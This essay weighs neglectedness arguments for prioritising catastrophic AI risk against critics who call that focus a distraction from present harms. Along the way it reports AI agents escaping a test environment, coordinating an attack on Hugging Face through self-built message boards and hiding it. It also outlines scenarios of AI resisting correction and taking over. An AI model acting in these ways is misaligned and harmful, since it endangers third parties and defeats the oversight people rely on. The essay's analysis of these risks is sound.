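# Neglectedness arguments for focusing on catastrophic AI risk, and the critique that this focus is a distraction

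## The dispute and its terms

Artificial intelligence can do harm on very different scales. A chatbot may encourage a suicidal user to self-harm, while a future system may help a small group build a biological weapon or may escape human control. People who work on these problems disagree about which should get most of the effort. Some argue that safety work should focus mainly on catastrophic risks, because markets and regulators already give companies reasons to deal with everyday harms. Critics reply that talk of catastrophe makes things worse by drawing attention and money away from people whom AI is hurting now.

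### The harms and the words for them

Product harm is harm that a released AI product does now, to its users or to third parties. In a well-known case, researchers led by Ziad Obermeyer showed in *Science* in 2019 that a score American hospitals used to pick patients for extra care was based on past medical spending as a measure of need. Because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, the score rated Black patients as healthier than they were, and fewer of them got the extra care. Other examples of product harm are sexual deepfakes of real people and chatbots encouraging self-harm.

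A company's trust-and-safety team writes the usage rules, looks for abuse and responds when something goes wrong on a live product. If teenagers use an image generator to make fake nude images of their classmates, the team blocks the prompts and closes the accounts. Most AI companies keep this work separate from research on whether a more capable model might deceive its makers.

Frontier risk, or catastrophic risk, is the risk of catastrophe from the most capable AI systems. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) describe two routes to it. The first is accidents and misuse. They cite a 2022 experiment in which researchers used an AI system built to design medicines to generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known weapon. The second is loss of control, in which a system pursues goals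 that its makers did not intend and cannot correct.

Loss of control now has a small real example. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Futrelle (2026), in *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*, outside investigators found a month later that about 1,200 agents had coordinated the attack through message boards they had built for themselves, and had then tried to cover it up. The incident was not a catastrophe, but it belongs under frontier risk because a more capable swarm might cause one by attacking a target where a breach would do more harm.

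Existential risk is the part of frontier risk that involves human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the usual story, as Swoboda and colleagues set it out, nobody manages to specify exactly what goals an AI system should have. Whatever its goals are, staying switched on and gathering resources will help it achieve them, so it resists correction. If it has also become far more intelligent than people, perhaps by improving its own design, the resistance succeeds. Swoboda and colleagues would keep the word "existential" for extinction alone, because most of the public argument is about extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord also counts a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out. This wider meaning seems better, because an AI takeover might leave people alive but powerless. Under both definitions, existential risk is narrower than catastrophic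 risk. An engineered pandemic that killed fifty million people, for example, would be a catastrophe but not an existential one.

That difference matters most to those who accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, or in its strong form the top one. Many more people may live in the future than are alive today. Extinction would prevent all of those lives, whereas humanity could recover from the pandemic. Longtermists therefore give existential risk enormous weight even when its probability is low. But there are other reasons to worry about existential risk, and treating longtermism as the only one causes a good deal of confusion.

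### Two communities

The two sides roughly correspond to two research communities. One, usually called "AI ethics", studies present harms and who is accountable for them. Its best-known figure is probably Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute and co-founded the non-profit Black in AI. Gebru told Satyanarayana, in *Timnit Gebru* (2026), that the field of AI was "corporate-driven and sloppy", and complained of missing documentation and of systems tested on their own training data. Other members include the linguist Emily Bender and Joy Buolamwini, whose Algorithmic Justice League campaigns against biased systems. Many of these researchers publish at FAccT, a conference on fairness, accountability and transparency.

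The community centred on catastrophic AI risk is called "AI safety". Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace it to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that a superintelligent machine could end humanity. The 2016 paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a set of engineering problems, such as reward hacking, where a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good, has strongly influenced the field. The field's institutions include the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems and helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. A large part of the community works at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is one reason the critics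 distrust it.

The two communities tend to explain failure differently. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers look for a badly specified objective, while ethics researchers look for social inequalities that the machine has absorbed and scaled up. Both explanations apply to the hospital score. Its designers wanted to measure need but measured spending instead, which is a clear case of a badly specified objective. The measure was racially biased because of how American medicine spends its money.

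To measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics research are in practice, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and used keywords and a language model to pick out 6,442 on safety or ethics. About 45% of these matched only safety keywords, 46% only ethics keywords, and 9.5% both. In the co-author network, 83.1% of collaborations stayed on one side of the divide, but 51% of authors with at least two papers had work that mixed the two vocabularies. The 83.1% figure probably leaves these authors out or assigns each of them to one side, because it fits exactly with the separate figures for safety (73.5% of collaborations stay inside the group) and ethics (68.2%) if the calculation included only two kinds of author. Keywords are a crude test of what someone works on, so 51% may well be too high. Even so, the apparent separation between the two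 groups is partly a result of the method.

Prominent people on different sides of the dispute also work together. Bengio, Clare and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists among its authors Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, who have both warned of human extinction. It also lists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who became known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI, and Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's work on an AI bill of rights.

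### Why "present versus future" is a poor label

Journalists and the participants themselves often describe the dispute as one between present and future harms. The label fits badly on both sides.

Most people who fear an AI catastrophe think that if it comes, it will come soon. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Someone who believed that could think the risk urgent without accepting longtermism or caring about future generations. Critics object that nobody has shown extinction to be likely; they rarely object that it is too far off. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, whom Swoboda and colleagues quote, called the idea of AI destroying humanity "very unlikely and speculative". Some of the critics' own concerns are also partly forecasts,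 for instance that AI will displace workers on a large scale or concentrate power in a few companies.

A better distinction is between grounded risks, which rest on documented cases, and speculative ones, which rest on an argument about what might happen. Bias in medical scoring is a grounded risk, while human extinction is necessarily speculative because it can happen only once. Calling a risk speculative need not be a criticism, since a speculative risk can still deserve attention. Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, defends the old risk-management rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before it deserves attention.

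Risks can also move across this line, which they could not do if it were drawn by date. In 2023, AI agents escaping their makers and attacking a third party was a thought experiment. By September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had each disclosed a case. The step from there to disaster remains speculative, and informed people disagree widely about how large it is. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, wrote that it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" (quoted by Futrelle). Many critics would put it far lower. So the two sides disagree much more about how probable and how large the risks are than about when the harm falls.

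### The two arguments

A problem is neglected when few people or little money go to it. The neglectedness argument holds that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, perhaps an irreversible one, and that few people work on preventing it. Proponents say that harms from today's products already get attention from trust-and-safety teams, journalists, courts and regulators, and that customers can leave. They conclude that one more person or dollar does more good when it goes to catastrophic risk.

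Critics who call the focus on catastrophic AI risk a distraction argue that AI systems already injure, exploit and discriminate against people, and that the evidence of this is plentiful. In their view, talk of extinction, much of it from the companies that sell AI, draws limited attention, money and legislators' time towards a speculative danger and lets the companies avoid answering for what they do now. Emily Bender made this argument to the BBC in the spring of 2026, saying that the companies are telling people to "look over here" and ignore "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation". Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reproduces her remarks.

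The neglectedness argument is about where the next unit of effort should go. The distraction critique rests on a causal claim, the distraction hypothesis, which holds that attention to catastrophic AI risk reduces the attention or resources that present harms get. Both could be true. If so, a successful campaign about catastrophe would leave fewer people working on present harms, making those harms more neglected than the neglectedness argument assumes.

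### From 2023 to 2026

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety followed with a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war (quoted in full in Lennard 2026, *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*). Its hundreds of signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In June a *Nature* editorial urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday tomorrow when AI posed risks today, and in July the *Washington Post* called the danger "purely hypothetical". Price later answered that *Nature* could not have had the expertise to dismiss the danger so confidently. The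 dispute intensified again in the second week of September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who had earlier worked at OpenAI, resigned and wrote on X that both companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". The post drew 159 million views, according to Newton (2026) in *The AI safety vibe shift*, and Hubinger, still at Anthropic, publicly agreed with it. Within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk were calling for a slowdown, and Lennard was calling such talk "a highly convenient way" of not addressing harms already known. On 1 October, in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru accused companies of "regulatory capture", meaning that they were gaining control of the rules meant to bind them. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares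 to the public, the Center for AI Safety led a statement against the company's risk-taking, which more than 1,000 people have signed (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #86*).

Little of what Coxon said was new. Newton points out that Hubinger had been posting similar warnings for years. But the Hugging Face attack had changed the context, and Coxon was harder to accuse of using doom as a sales pitch, having resigned two months before their Anthropic shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Coxon's resignation doesn't clear the chief executives of that accusation, since they stood to gain a great deal from looking both powerful and responsible.

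The 2026 dispute also divided people who agree on most other things. In the same month, the socialist magazine *Jacobin* published essays on both sides. Branko Marcetic's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) argued that the damage from AI can be seen without waiting for a catastrophe. Leigh Phillips's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026) granted that the industry exaggerates, but held that the people warning of the risk now include independent academics and regulators with no product to sell.

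### Four decisions

People use these arguments to guide at least four different decisions, and an argument that works for one of them may fail for another.

The smallest decision is one person's choice of career. A machine learning graduate who could join either METR or Gebru's institute will not noticeably weaken the field they turn down. They can reasonably ask where one more person would help most, and which work they would be good at.

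Donors face much the same question as people deciding what to work on, but with more freedom, because a budget is easier to divide than a working life. They also have to consider what other donors fund. If a large foundation moves all its grants to catastrophic risk, the work it stops funding may become the best option for the next donor.

According to the neglectedness argument, outsiders can leave product harms to the company's trust-and-safety team. The company cannot use the same reasoning to divide its own research budget, because it decides how large that team is. It also made the product, so it owes something to the people the product hurts, whatever the return on the next dollar.

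Governments have limited time and political attention for legislation, as well as limited money. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Work on that bill leaves Congress less time for bills on discrimination or deepfakes, although alarm about superintelligence could also build support for those bills. Agencies can change their priorities too. Phillips describes Britain's AI Security Institute as having shifted from ethical concerns to cyberwarfare and catastrophic risks. If the distraction hypothesis holds anywhere, it should show up in government decisions like these. By contrast, the neglectedness argument is used mainly by effective altruists advising individual donors and job-seekers, whose choices are usually too small to change what everyone else does.

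## What neglectedness is and when it is a reason to act

Effective altruists usually make such choices with a framework of three factors: importance, tractability and neglectedness. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, created the first version. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours then turned it into a formula, which appears in 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*. Anyone choosing a problem wants to know how much good one more person or dollar would do there. Since that is hard to estimate directly, the formula splits it into three ratios:

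good done / extra person = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra person)

The ratios are called scale, solvability and neglectedness, in that order. Each denominator is also the next numerator, so the percentages cancel and leave good done per extra person. Suppose that wiping out a disease would save a million years of healthy life, so each 1% of the job saves 10,000 years. Suppose also that 1% more staff would get 0.1% of the job done, and that 200 people work on it, so one more is a 0.5% increase. The extra person then saves 10,000 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500 years. If 20,000 people already worked on the disease and the other two ratios were the same, the extra person would save only 5 years.

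Because the percentages cancel, anyone who knew all three ratios would already know the answer, so why split it into factors? Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, grants that under idealised definitions the product equals expected value. But he adds that such definitions stop the factors from being rules of thumb, and probably don't describe how people use them. The split still seems useful for a problem like AI catastrophe. Hardly anyone has a reliable intuition about what $1,000 would do to prevent one, but we can count the people working on it and argue separately about what success would be worth. The formula is less useful where good direct estimates exist, as they do for malaria nets.

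The numbers vary so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores each factor on a logarithmic scale, where a two-point difference represents a tenfold difference. Users add the three scores instead of multiplying them, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. A problem with ten full-time workers scores 10 for neglectedness, one with 1,000 scores 6, and one with 100,000 scores 2. By 80,000 Hours' figures, the world spends about $300 billion a year on global health and under $100 million on tackling factory farming, a difference of at least 3,000-fold, or about seven points.

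Scale has the widest range, from 0 to 16 points. A problem gets 14 if solving it would cut the risk of extinction by 1%, or if solving it would save a billion years of healthy life every year. 80,000 Hours calls such exchange rates extremely uncertain, says its own scoring is longtermist, and invites people with other values to define scale differently. In a comparison of AI catastrophe with product harm, the definition of scale could matter more than the number of people working on each problem. Someone who values a given cut in extinction risk at a hundredth of what 80,000 Hours does would take four points off its score.

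### Why crowding lowers the return

The number of people working on a problem is not enough to predict what one more would achieve. Some people also call a problem neglected when they care about it much more than society does. The headcount and this difference in concern are both fairly easy to measure but, as Oesterheld points out, they matter only as signs that there are promising projects that no one has taken on.

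Diminishing returns provide the link. People tend to take the best opportunities first, which leaves worse ones for those who come later. 80,000 Hours thinks that returns most likely diminish logarithmically. Let R be the effort a problem has received so far and S its scale, adjusted here for how solvable it is. Then

benefit = S × ln R

where ln is the natural logarithm. The benefit of one more unit of effort is the derivative of this with respect to R:

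marginal return = S / R

Every doubling of effort adds the same benefit, S × ln 2, or about 0.69 × S. Growing from 10,000 people to 20,000 takes a hundred times as many recruits as growing from 100 to 200, so each recruit achieves a hundredth as much. sbehmer's *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* (2018) works through this model and connects it to the three ratios. Neglectedness in the formula is 1/R. It predicts the marginal return well only if solvability, the share of the problem that a given percentage increase in effort solves, doesn't rise as problems get more crowded.

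Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's former Future of Humanity Institute, explains why returns would be logarithmic by modelling a field as many separate problems. Their difficulty varies enormously and has little to do with how valuable the solutions are. For example, a field might have ten problems that take one year of work each, ten that take ten years and ten that take a hundred. If researchers begin with the easiest, the first ten take 10 years of work in total, the next ten take 100 and the last ten take 1,000. Each batch is worth about the same, so each tenfold increase in effort adds about the same benefit.

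The logarithmic rule fits less well when researchers cannot tell which problems are easy and work on all of them at once. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before. Under the rule, the marginal return should halve when total effort rises from 1,000 units to 2,000. In the model it fell by a factor of only 1.4, though with 200 problems the factor was 1.9, close to the expected 2. The reasoning behind the rule also fails if one discovery is worth far more than all the others, and it is least reliable at the very start and end of a field.

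Cotton-Barratt also collects some historical evidence in a companion essay. In 1978 Nicholas Rescher observed that first-rate scientific discoveries arrived at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially, which is what logarithmic returns would produce. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow the same pattern, though a shortage of easy discoveries may not be the whole reason. Roland Wagner-Döbler counted first-rate contributors to various fields and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root relationship in young ones. Under a square root, a hundredfold increase in effort cuts the marginal return only tenfold. Research on AI catastrophe is a young field, so as it grows its marginal returns may fall more slowly than S/R implies.

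How fast returns diminish also depends on what counts as output. When a commenter cited evidence of diminishing returns in research, sbehmer replied with the example of computer chips, from the same study. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. But each doubling now adds about a million times as many transistors, so each researcher adds about 58,000 times as many. For altruistic work, the absolute number seems the right measure, since saving a life is worth the same however many have already been saved. The chip evidence therefore gives little support to the claim that returns diminish in preventing harm.

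Thomas Kwa argues in *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* (2022) that if returns are roughly logarithmic, problems can't differ as much in solvability as they do in scale. Kwa starts with a problem that one doubling of effort has a 10% chance of solving. A problem ten times less solvable would need ten doublings, about 1,000 times the present effort, for the same 10% chance, and Kwa thinks most problems that can be solved at all are easier than that. A problem ten times more solvable would be solved after one doubling, and such problems are rare. Most problems therefore fall within a 100-fold range of solvability. If this is right, learning that some product harm is easier to solve than catastrophic AI risk won't usually change the mind of someone who thinks the AI risk is 10,000 times larger in scale.

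### Where one problem ends and another begins

Two invented problems show how much such comparisons depend on where the boundaries of each problem are drawn. Problem A has a scale of 1,000 and 1,000 people working on it, so one more person returns 1,000/1,000 = 1. Problem B has a scale of 100 and 10,000 people, so one more returns 0.01. A looks 100 times better because its scale is ten times larger and its workforce is ten times smaller.

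Suppose that a narrow part of B has a fifth of B's scale but only 50 of its 10,000 people. One more person there returns 20/50 = 0.4, so A's lead shrinks from 100-fold to 2.5-fold. A can be uneven as well. If 900 of its people work on a fashionable part with a scale of 100, one more person there returns only 0.11, less than in the narrow part of B.

| Where the next person goes | Scale (S) | People already there (R) | Return (S/R) |
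|---|---|---|---|
| Problem A as a whole | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| Fashionable part of A | 100 | 900 | 0.11 |
| Rest of A | 900 | 100 | 9 |
| Problem B as a whole | 100 | 10,000 | 0.01 |
| Narrow part of B | 20 | 50 | 0.4 |
| Rest of B | 80 | 9,950 | 0.008 |

A 2.5-fold gap is small enough for other considerations to outweigh it. 80,000 Hours believes that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Someone with an unusual talent for the narrow part of B should probably work there, even if A is the better problem for most people.

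80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health because it is an especially promising part of global health, and a motivated person could make almost any problem look more or less pressing by redefining it. This matters for the AI dispute because "present harms" covers discrimination, deepfakes, labour conditions and more, and some of these get far more attention than others. It would be more informative to compare research on loss of control with research on a specific present harm, such as how chatbots respond to suicidal users.

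People can also easily use one boundary for scale and another for neglectedness. Someone might count the whole danger of AI catastrophe towards A's scale, but only self-described AI safety researchers towards its workforce. That would leave out the security engineers who stop thieves from copying a dangerous model and the biologists who watch for new epidemics. If including them raised A's workforce from 1,000 to 5,000, its return would fall to 0.2, below the narrow part of B. For this reason, 80,000 Hours tells readers to assess scale and neglectedness together.

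Some effective altruists would go further and compare solutions rather than problems. *There can be highly neglected solutions to less-neglected problems* recommends counting the people and money behind each solution. Governments and donors spend hundreds of millions of dollars a year on preventing nuclear war and nuclear winter, but only a small fraction goes to work on feeding people if a war blocked out the sun. A donor who dismissed nuclear war as already well funded would miss this. However, the essay wrongly describes rainforest protection as a neglected solution to climate change. A commenter replied that almost nothing in climate philanthropy is as well funded. Outsiders can easily assume that nobody is funding a solution when they just haven't heard much about it.

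In the discussion of that essay, a defender of the usual approach replied that a problem is just a cluster of solutions, and that people can define it at any level, from international development down to malaria nets in a single village. Narrow targets suit a donor giving money this year better than a student, because the best solutions will probably have changed by the time the student has trained. Another commenter argued that choosing the right problem accounts for most of the difference in impact. Giving cash to the world's poorest people does perhaps 100 times as much good as spending it in a rich country, and malaria nets do more than 1,000 times as much, so choosing nets over cash adds a further factor of ten or so. That is a reasonable defence of starting with problems, but choosing carefully among solutions can still make a large difference.

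### Good and bad reasons for neglect

Some problems are neglected for good reason. Kwa quotes the mathematician Richard Hamming, who recalled that nobody at Bell Labs worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity because they had no way to attack these problems, even though success would have guaranteed a Nobel Prize. One of Kwa's readers saw a parallel in AI, where the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation, reportedly found no promising way to attack the core problem. If so, this weakens the case for funding more research on that problem, but it has much less bearing on work against the misuse of AI to make biological weapons.

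80,000 Hours accepts the general point, and treats neglect as a good sign only when other people neglect the problem for bad reasons. It suggests asking whether there is any reason to expect that markets, governments or other altruists won't solve the problem. The neglectedness argument holds for catastrophic risk only if there is such a reason for all three, and if markets and governments do a tolerable job on product harms.

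The test matters because other funders respond to diminishing returns too. In sbehmer's limiting case, all funders are well informed and share the same values, so they move money to whatever has the highest marginal return until the returns are equal. With 11,000 people to divide between problems A and B, such funders would put 10,000 on A and 1,000 on B, and one more person would return 0.1 on either. B would then be no better a choice than A, despite having a tenth as many people. If nobody were working on a third problem, the most likely explanation would be that it was a worse choice than both.

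Many real funders, however, are partly informed and share some of one's values. Suppose two problems look equally important and solvable to a donor, but one gets ten times as much money. The other funders may be irrational or care about different things. They may also know something the donor doesn't, and to the extent that they do, neglect is a weaker signal than S/R implies. sbehmer advises looking for neglect with a cause unrelated to how much good the work would do, the clearest being a difference in values.

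Suppose society values A at a tenth of what a donor thinks it is worth. Everyone else then sees A and B as equal in scale, so the 11,000 people split evenly between them. By the donor's values, one more person on A returns 1,000/5,500, or about 0.18, compared with 0.018 on B. A donor who cares ten times as much about a problem as other people do can expect ten times the impact there. 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to future generations, whose interests it thinks society dramatically undervalues.

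This is a good argument for people who share that view of future generations, but it does not settle the disagreement about facts. If Melanie Mitchell is right that AI is very unlikely to destroy humanity, that is enough to explain why few people work to prevent it. Some product harms, meanwhile, may be neglected for bad reasons. The patients passed over because of the American hospital score probably did not know it existed, so they could not complain about it or go elsewhere.

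### Problems that don't follow the curve

The logarithmic rule is a default for people who know little about a problem's structure, and some problems clearly depart from it. In the simplest exceptions, returns are linear. Kwa's example is a pile of trash in a backyard, where each truckload costs about the same to remove. Some trust-and-safety work is probably like this. If a company has a long backlog of abuse reports, the hundredth moderator may clear about as many as the tenth. The number of moderators it already has is then a poor guide to the value of hiring another, at least until the backlog is gone. Returns would still diminish, however, if the team dealt with the worst reports first.

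Other problems bring benefits only once they are completely solved. A half-developed vaccine protects nobody, and an AI system that is safe in nine situations out of ten might still cause a catastrophe in the tenth. Critics within effective altruism object that "good done per % solved" means little in such cases, because nearly all the good comes with the last step. They add that every hour of work needed to reach a solution is equally valuable, so there is no reason to prefer problems that few people work on.

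Kwa replies in the discussion of the essay that people usually don't know in advance how much work the last step will take. Suppose a problem needs between 100 and 100,000 years of work, and the amount is equally likely to fall in each tenfold band. Going from 100 years of work to 1,000 has a one-in-three chance of solving it and takes 900 more years of work. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 also has a one-in-three chance, seen from the start, but takes 90,000 more. An average year of early work therefore adds 100 times as much to the chance of success as an average year of late work, even though partial progress is worth nothing.

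This works only while the amount needed is very uncertain. When COVID-19 appeared, nobody had yet spent anything on a vaccine for it, but going from $1 million to $2 million was not going to vaccinate billions of people, while going from $100 billion to $200 billion might. The commenter who raised this case in reply to Kwa noted that early money can still be valuable if it attracts later money, although in the pandemic the later money was coming anyway. Laws also have thresholds. A bill to pause advanced AI development does nothing until a majority votes for it, so a campaign that stops ten votes short has achieved little unless it makes the next attempt easier.

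Donny Feng argues that thresholds and rising returns are normal. Feng thinks progress on most real problems follows an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again, because early work builds infrastructure and experience that make later work more productive. The main example is solar power. Investment in renewable energy reached $386 billion in the first half of 2025, yet solar supplies only about 7% of the world's electricity, and further spending still lowers its price. Feng thinks a donor who avoided solar because it was crowded would miss the steepest part of the curve.

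Solar power has a lot of room to grow, but Feng's case for rising returns is weaker. In many industries, each doubling of total production cuts costs by a roughly constant percentage, and Cotton-Barratt shows that logarithmic returns can produce this pattern. Doubling total solar production was cheap when the industry was tiny but now takes hundreds of billions of dollars. So prices can keep falling while each extra dollar does less to lower them. Feng is more convincing about infrastructure and standards, which may do almost nothing until enough people use them.

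The rule also breaks down for problems that almost nobody works on. As R approaches zero, S/R grows without limit, which would make the most obscure problem in the world the best one to work on. 80,000 Hours guards against this by assuming that at least $1 million goes to any problem unless a thorough search has shown otherwise. In *A cause can be too neglected*, Šimčikas (2020) at first saw an advantage in the fact that nobody seemed to be working on the welfare of baitfish or of rodents fed to pet snakes, but later saw that it was also a disadvantage, because starting work on a new cause has set-up costs. One of Kwa's readers ruled out donating to adaptation to extreme heat after finding no organisation to fund. Donors concerned about catastrophic AI risk no longer have this difficulty, since they can choose among METR, the Center for AI Safety and others.

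### Work by other people and by future AI

People who are not trying to solve a problem do a good deal of the work on it. Few scientists study how to prevent ageing, for example, but 80,000 Hours thinks most of the progress on it probably comes from biomedical research done for other reasons. Because this indirect effort is so hard to measure, 80,000 Hours leaves it out of the neglectedness score and accounts for it under solvability. If biomedical researchers have already tried many of the promising ideas, doubling the number of dedicated ageing researchers will solve less of the problem. The same adjustment applies to AI. A company that trains its chatbot to follow instructions more reliably because customers want it to may also help prevent loss of control. The more of this work companies do, the less a donor can infer from the small number of dedicated safety researchers.

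Future effort is harder to account for. Research that nobody does today will often get done later, so Cotton-Barratt would measure the value of doing it now by how much further ahead the field is at each later date as a result. On this view, a problem that few people work on now may still be a poor choice if many more are about to start. 80,000 Hours has no general method for this, and recommends only that people avoid extreme neglectedness scores and consider where resources are heading.

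Many of the future workers may be AI systems. *Neglectedness should account for AI labour* argues that the total should include them, which could greatly change the ranking of problems. If AI systems added the equivalent of 9,000 people to problem A in time to matter, R would rise from 1,000 to 10,000 and the return from one more person would fall from 1 to 0.1. The essay's example is infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that contain infinite amounts of value. Hardly anyone works on it, but it can probably wait until AI can help.

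The essay gives four reasons why some work can't wait. The work may have a deadline, as with safety tests that a company has to finish before it launches a model. It may have to be done before AI reaches a certain level of ability. For instance, people may need ways to monitor the reasoning of a human-level AI before they can safely use it for anything else. AI systems may be bad at the task, or not trusted with it. Finally, the companies that control the systems may not want to use them for it.

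Much of the work on loss of control seems to meet at least one of these conditions. If the danger is that advanced AI will deceive the people who rely on it, those people can't simply leave the problem to it. But many product harms have deadlines too. Better AI in 2030 may prevent later cases of self-harm, but it will come too late for a teenager talking to a chatbot today. If a company would lose users or revenue by fixing a product harm, it may also prefer to use its AI systems for something else.

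## The case for putting catastrophic risk first

Set out in full, the argument for putting frontier risk first has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An AI catastrophe would do far more damage than today's product harms, and it is likely enough to take seriously.
2. Few people are working to prevent it.
3. More work would make it less likely.
4. Product harms already have people, laws and commercial incentives working against them.
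5. So the next researcher or dollar should go to frontier risk.

Premises 1 to 3 match the factors of scale, neglectedness and solvability. 80,000 Hours' current guide to the subject, *Loss of control*, covers all three, but it compares AI catastrophe with causes such as climate change, not with product harm. Premise 4 becomes relevant when someone asks why the effort shouldn't go to reducing discrimination or deepfakes instead.

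Premise 4 often appears as a quick retort. *Focus on existential risk is a distraction from the real issues* lists "We already have laws for current harms" among the stock replies to critics, though its author then takes the critics' side. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor similarly argue that for AI accidents, "in many cases, market forces will provide an adequate incentive", and that regulation should fill the gaps. They note that most high-risk industries already face heavy regulation whether or not they use AI, and that American state legislators introduced 700 AI-related bills in 2024 alone. But they don't conclude that catastrophic risk should come first, because they expect ordinary regulation and security to deal with frontier risk too.

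### Counting everyone who might live, or only people alive now

The longtermist version of premise 1 counts everyone who might ever live. Nick Bostrom estimated in 2013 that if Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, at least 10¹⁶ lives (ten million billion) are still to come. Cutting the chance of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth 100 million lives. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill argue in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021) that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions people face today, and they discuss AI safety as one way to influence that future.

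Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, reaches much the same practical conclusion without longtermism. Nanda gives people in the distant future significantly less weight than people alive today, but thinks at least a 1% chance of AI causing human extinction within Nanda's own lifetime is enough to support that conclusion. People want planes to crash far less often than 1% of the time, and they don't need a theory about future generations to want this. Nanda's actual estimate of the extinction risk is 10–20%.

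The two versions differ in how many lives they count. Suppose a donor has $1 billion, and malaria nets save one life for every $5,000. Spending the money on nets would save 200,000 lives. Spending it on AI safety would cut the risk of extinction by some small amount. To estimate the expected number of lives saved, the donor could multiply that reduction either by the 8 billion people alive now or by Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives.

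| Cut in extinction risk, in percentage points | Expected lives saved, people alive now | Expected lives saved, with future people |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 800,000 | 1 trillion |
| 0.0025 | 200,000 | 250 billion |
| 0.001 | 80,000 | 100 billion |
| 0.000001 | 80 | 100 million |

With future people included, AI safety beats nets in every row. With only people alive now included, it wins only if $1 billion cuts the risk by more than 0.0025 percentage points, which is one four-hundredth of the total if that risk is 1%. This seems achievable for a sum that would pay for a large part of the field's work for a year, but nobody can measure the reduction. A tenfold error in the guess would change the answer for someone who counts only the living, but not for a longtermist.

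Nanda allowed that someone could reasonably accept the argument about AI and still consider global poverty or factory farming a bigger problem. That position is much harder for a longtermist to accept, so longtermism does affect what people should do, as a commenter on Nanda's essay argued.

The two versions also differ on how bad a pandemic that killed 50 million people would be. Someone who counts only the living would consider it 1/160 as bad as extinction, while a longtermist who expects a full recovery would consider it about one two-hundred-millionth as bad. The present-generation version therefore gives much more support to work to guard against AI-assisted bioweapons that could kill millions but probably not everyone.

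### Whether the future is really that large

To reach his figure, Bostrom assumes that if humanity survives AI, it will also survive whatever comes afterwards. The philosopher David Thorstad challenges this assumption in *High Risk, Low Reward* (2023). If every century carries a 10% risk of extinction, humanity can expect to survive about nine more centuries, rather than the ten million that Bostrom assumed. Removing this century's risk completely would raise that number only to ten, because humanity would be sure to survive this century and could then expect nine more. With a 1% risk per century, the expected number would rise from 99 to 100, which is also a gain of one century.

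In general, if a century of human life has value v and people remove a fraction f of this century's risk, the benefit is

benefit = f × v

In this model, the value of the work doesn't depend on the size of the risk, because a higher risk makes the work more urgent but also shortens the future it protects. A century contains perhaps ten billion lives, so the longtermist stakes shrink to roughly the size of the stakes for people alive now.

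The usual reply is that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall sharply if people get through it. If this century's risk is 10% and the risk then drops to 0.01% per century for good, removing this century's risk adds about 1,000 centuries to humanity's expected future. Thorstad answers that the drop has to be very large and lasting, and few people have argued in detail that it would be. Those who worry about AI can suggest one cause, a well-behaved superintelligence that might protect humanity from other dangers, but this is a further prediction about a technology that nobody has built. The present-generation version of the argument is safer because it doesn't depend on that prediction.

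### How likely a catastrophe is

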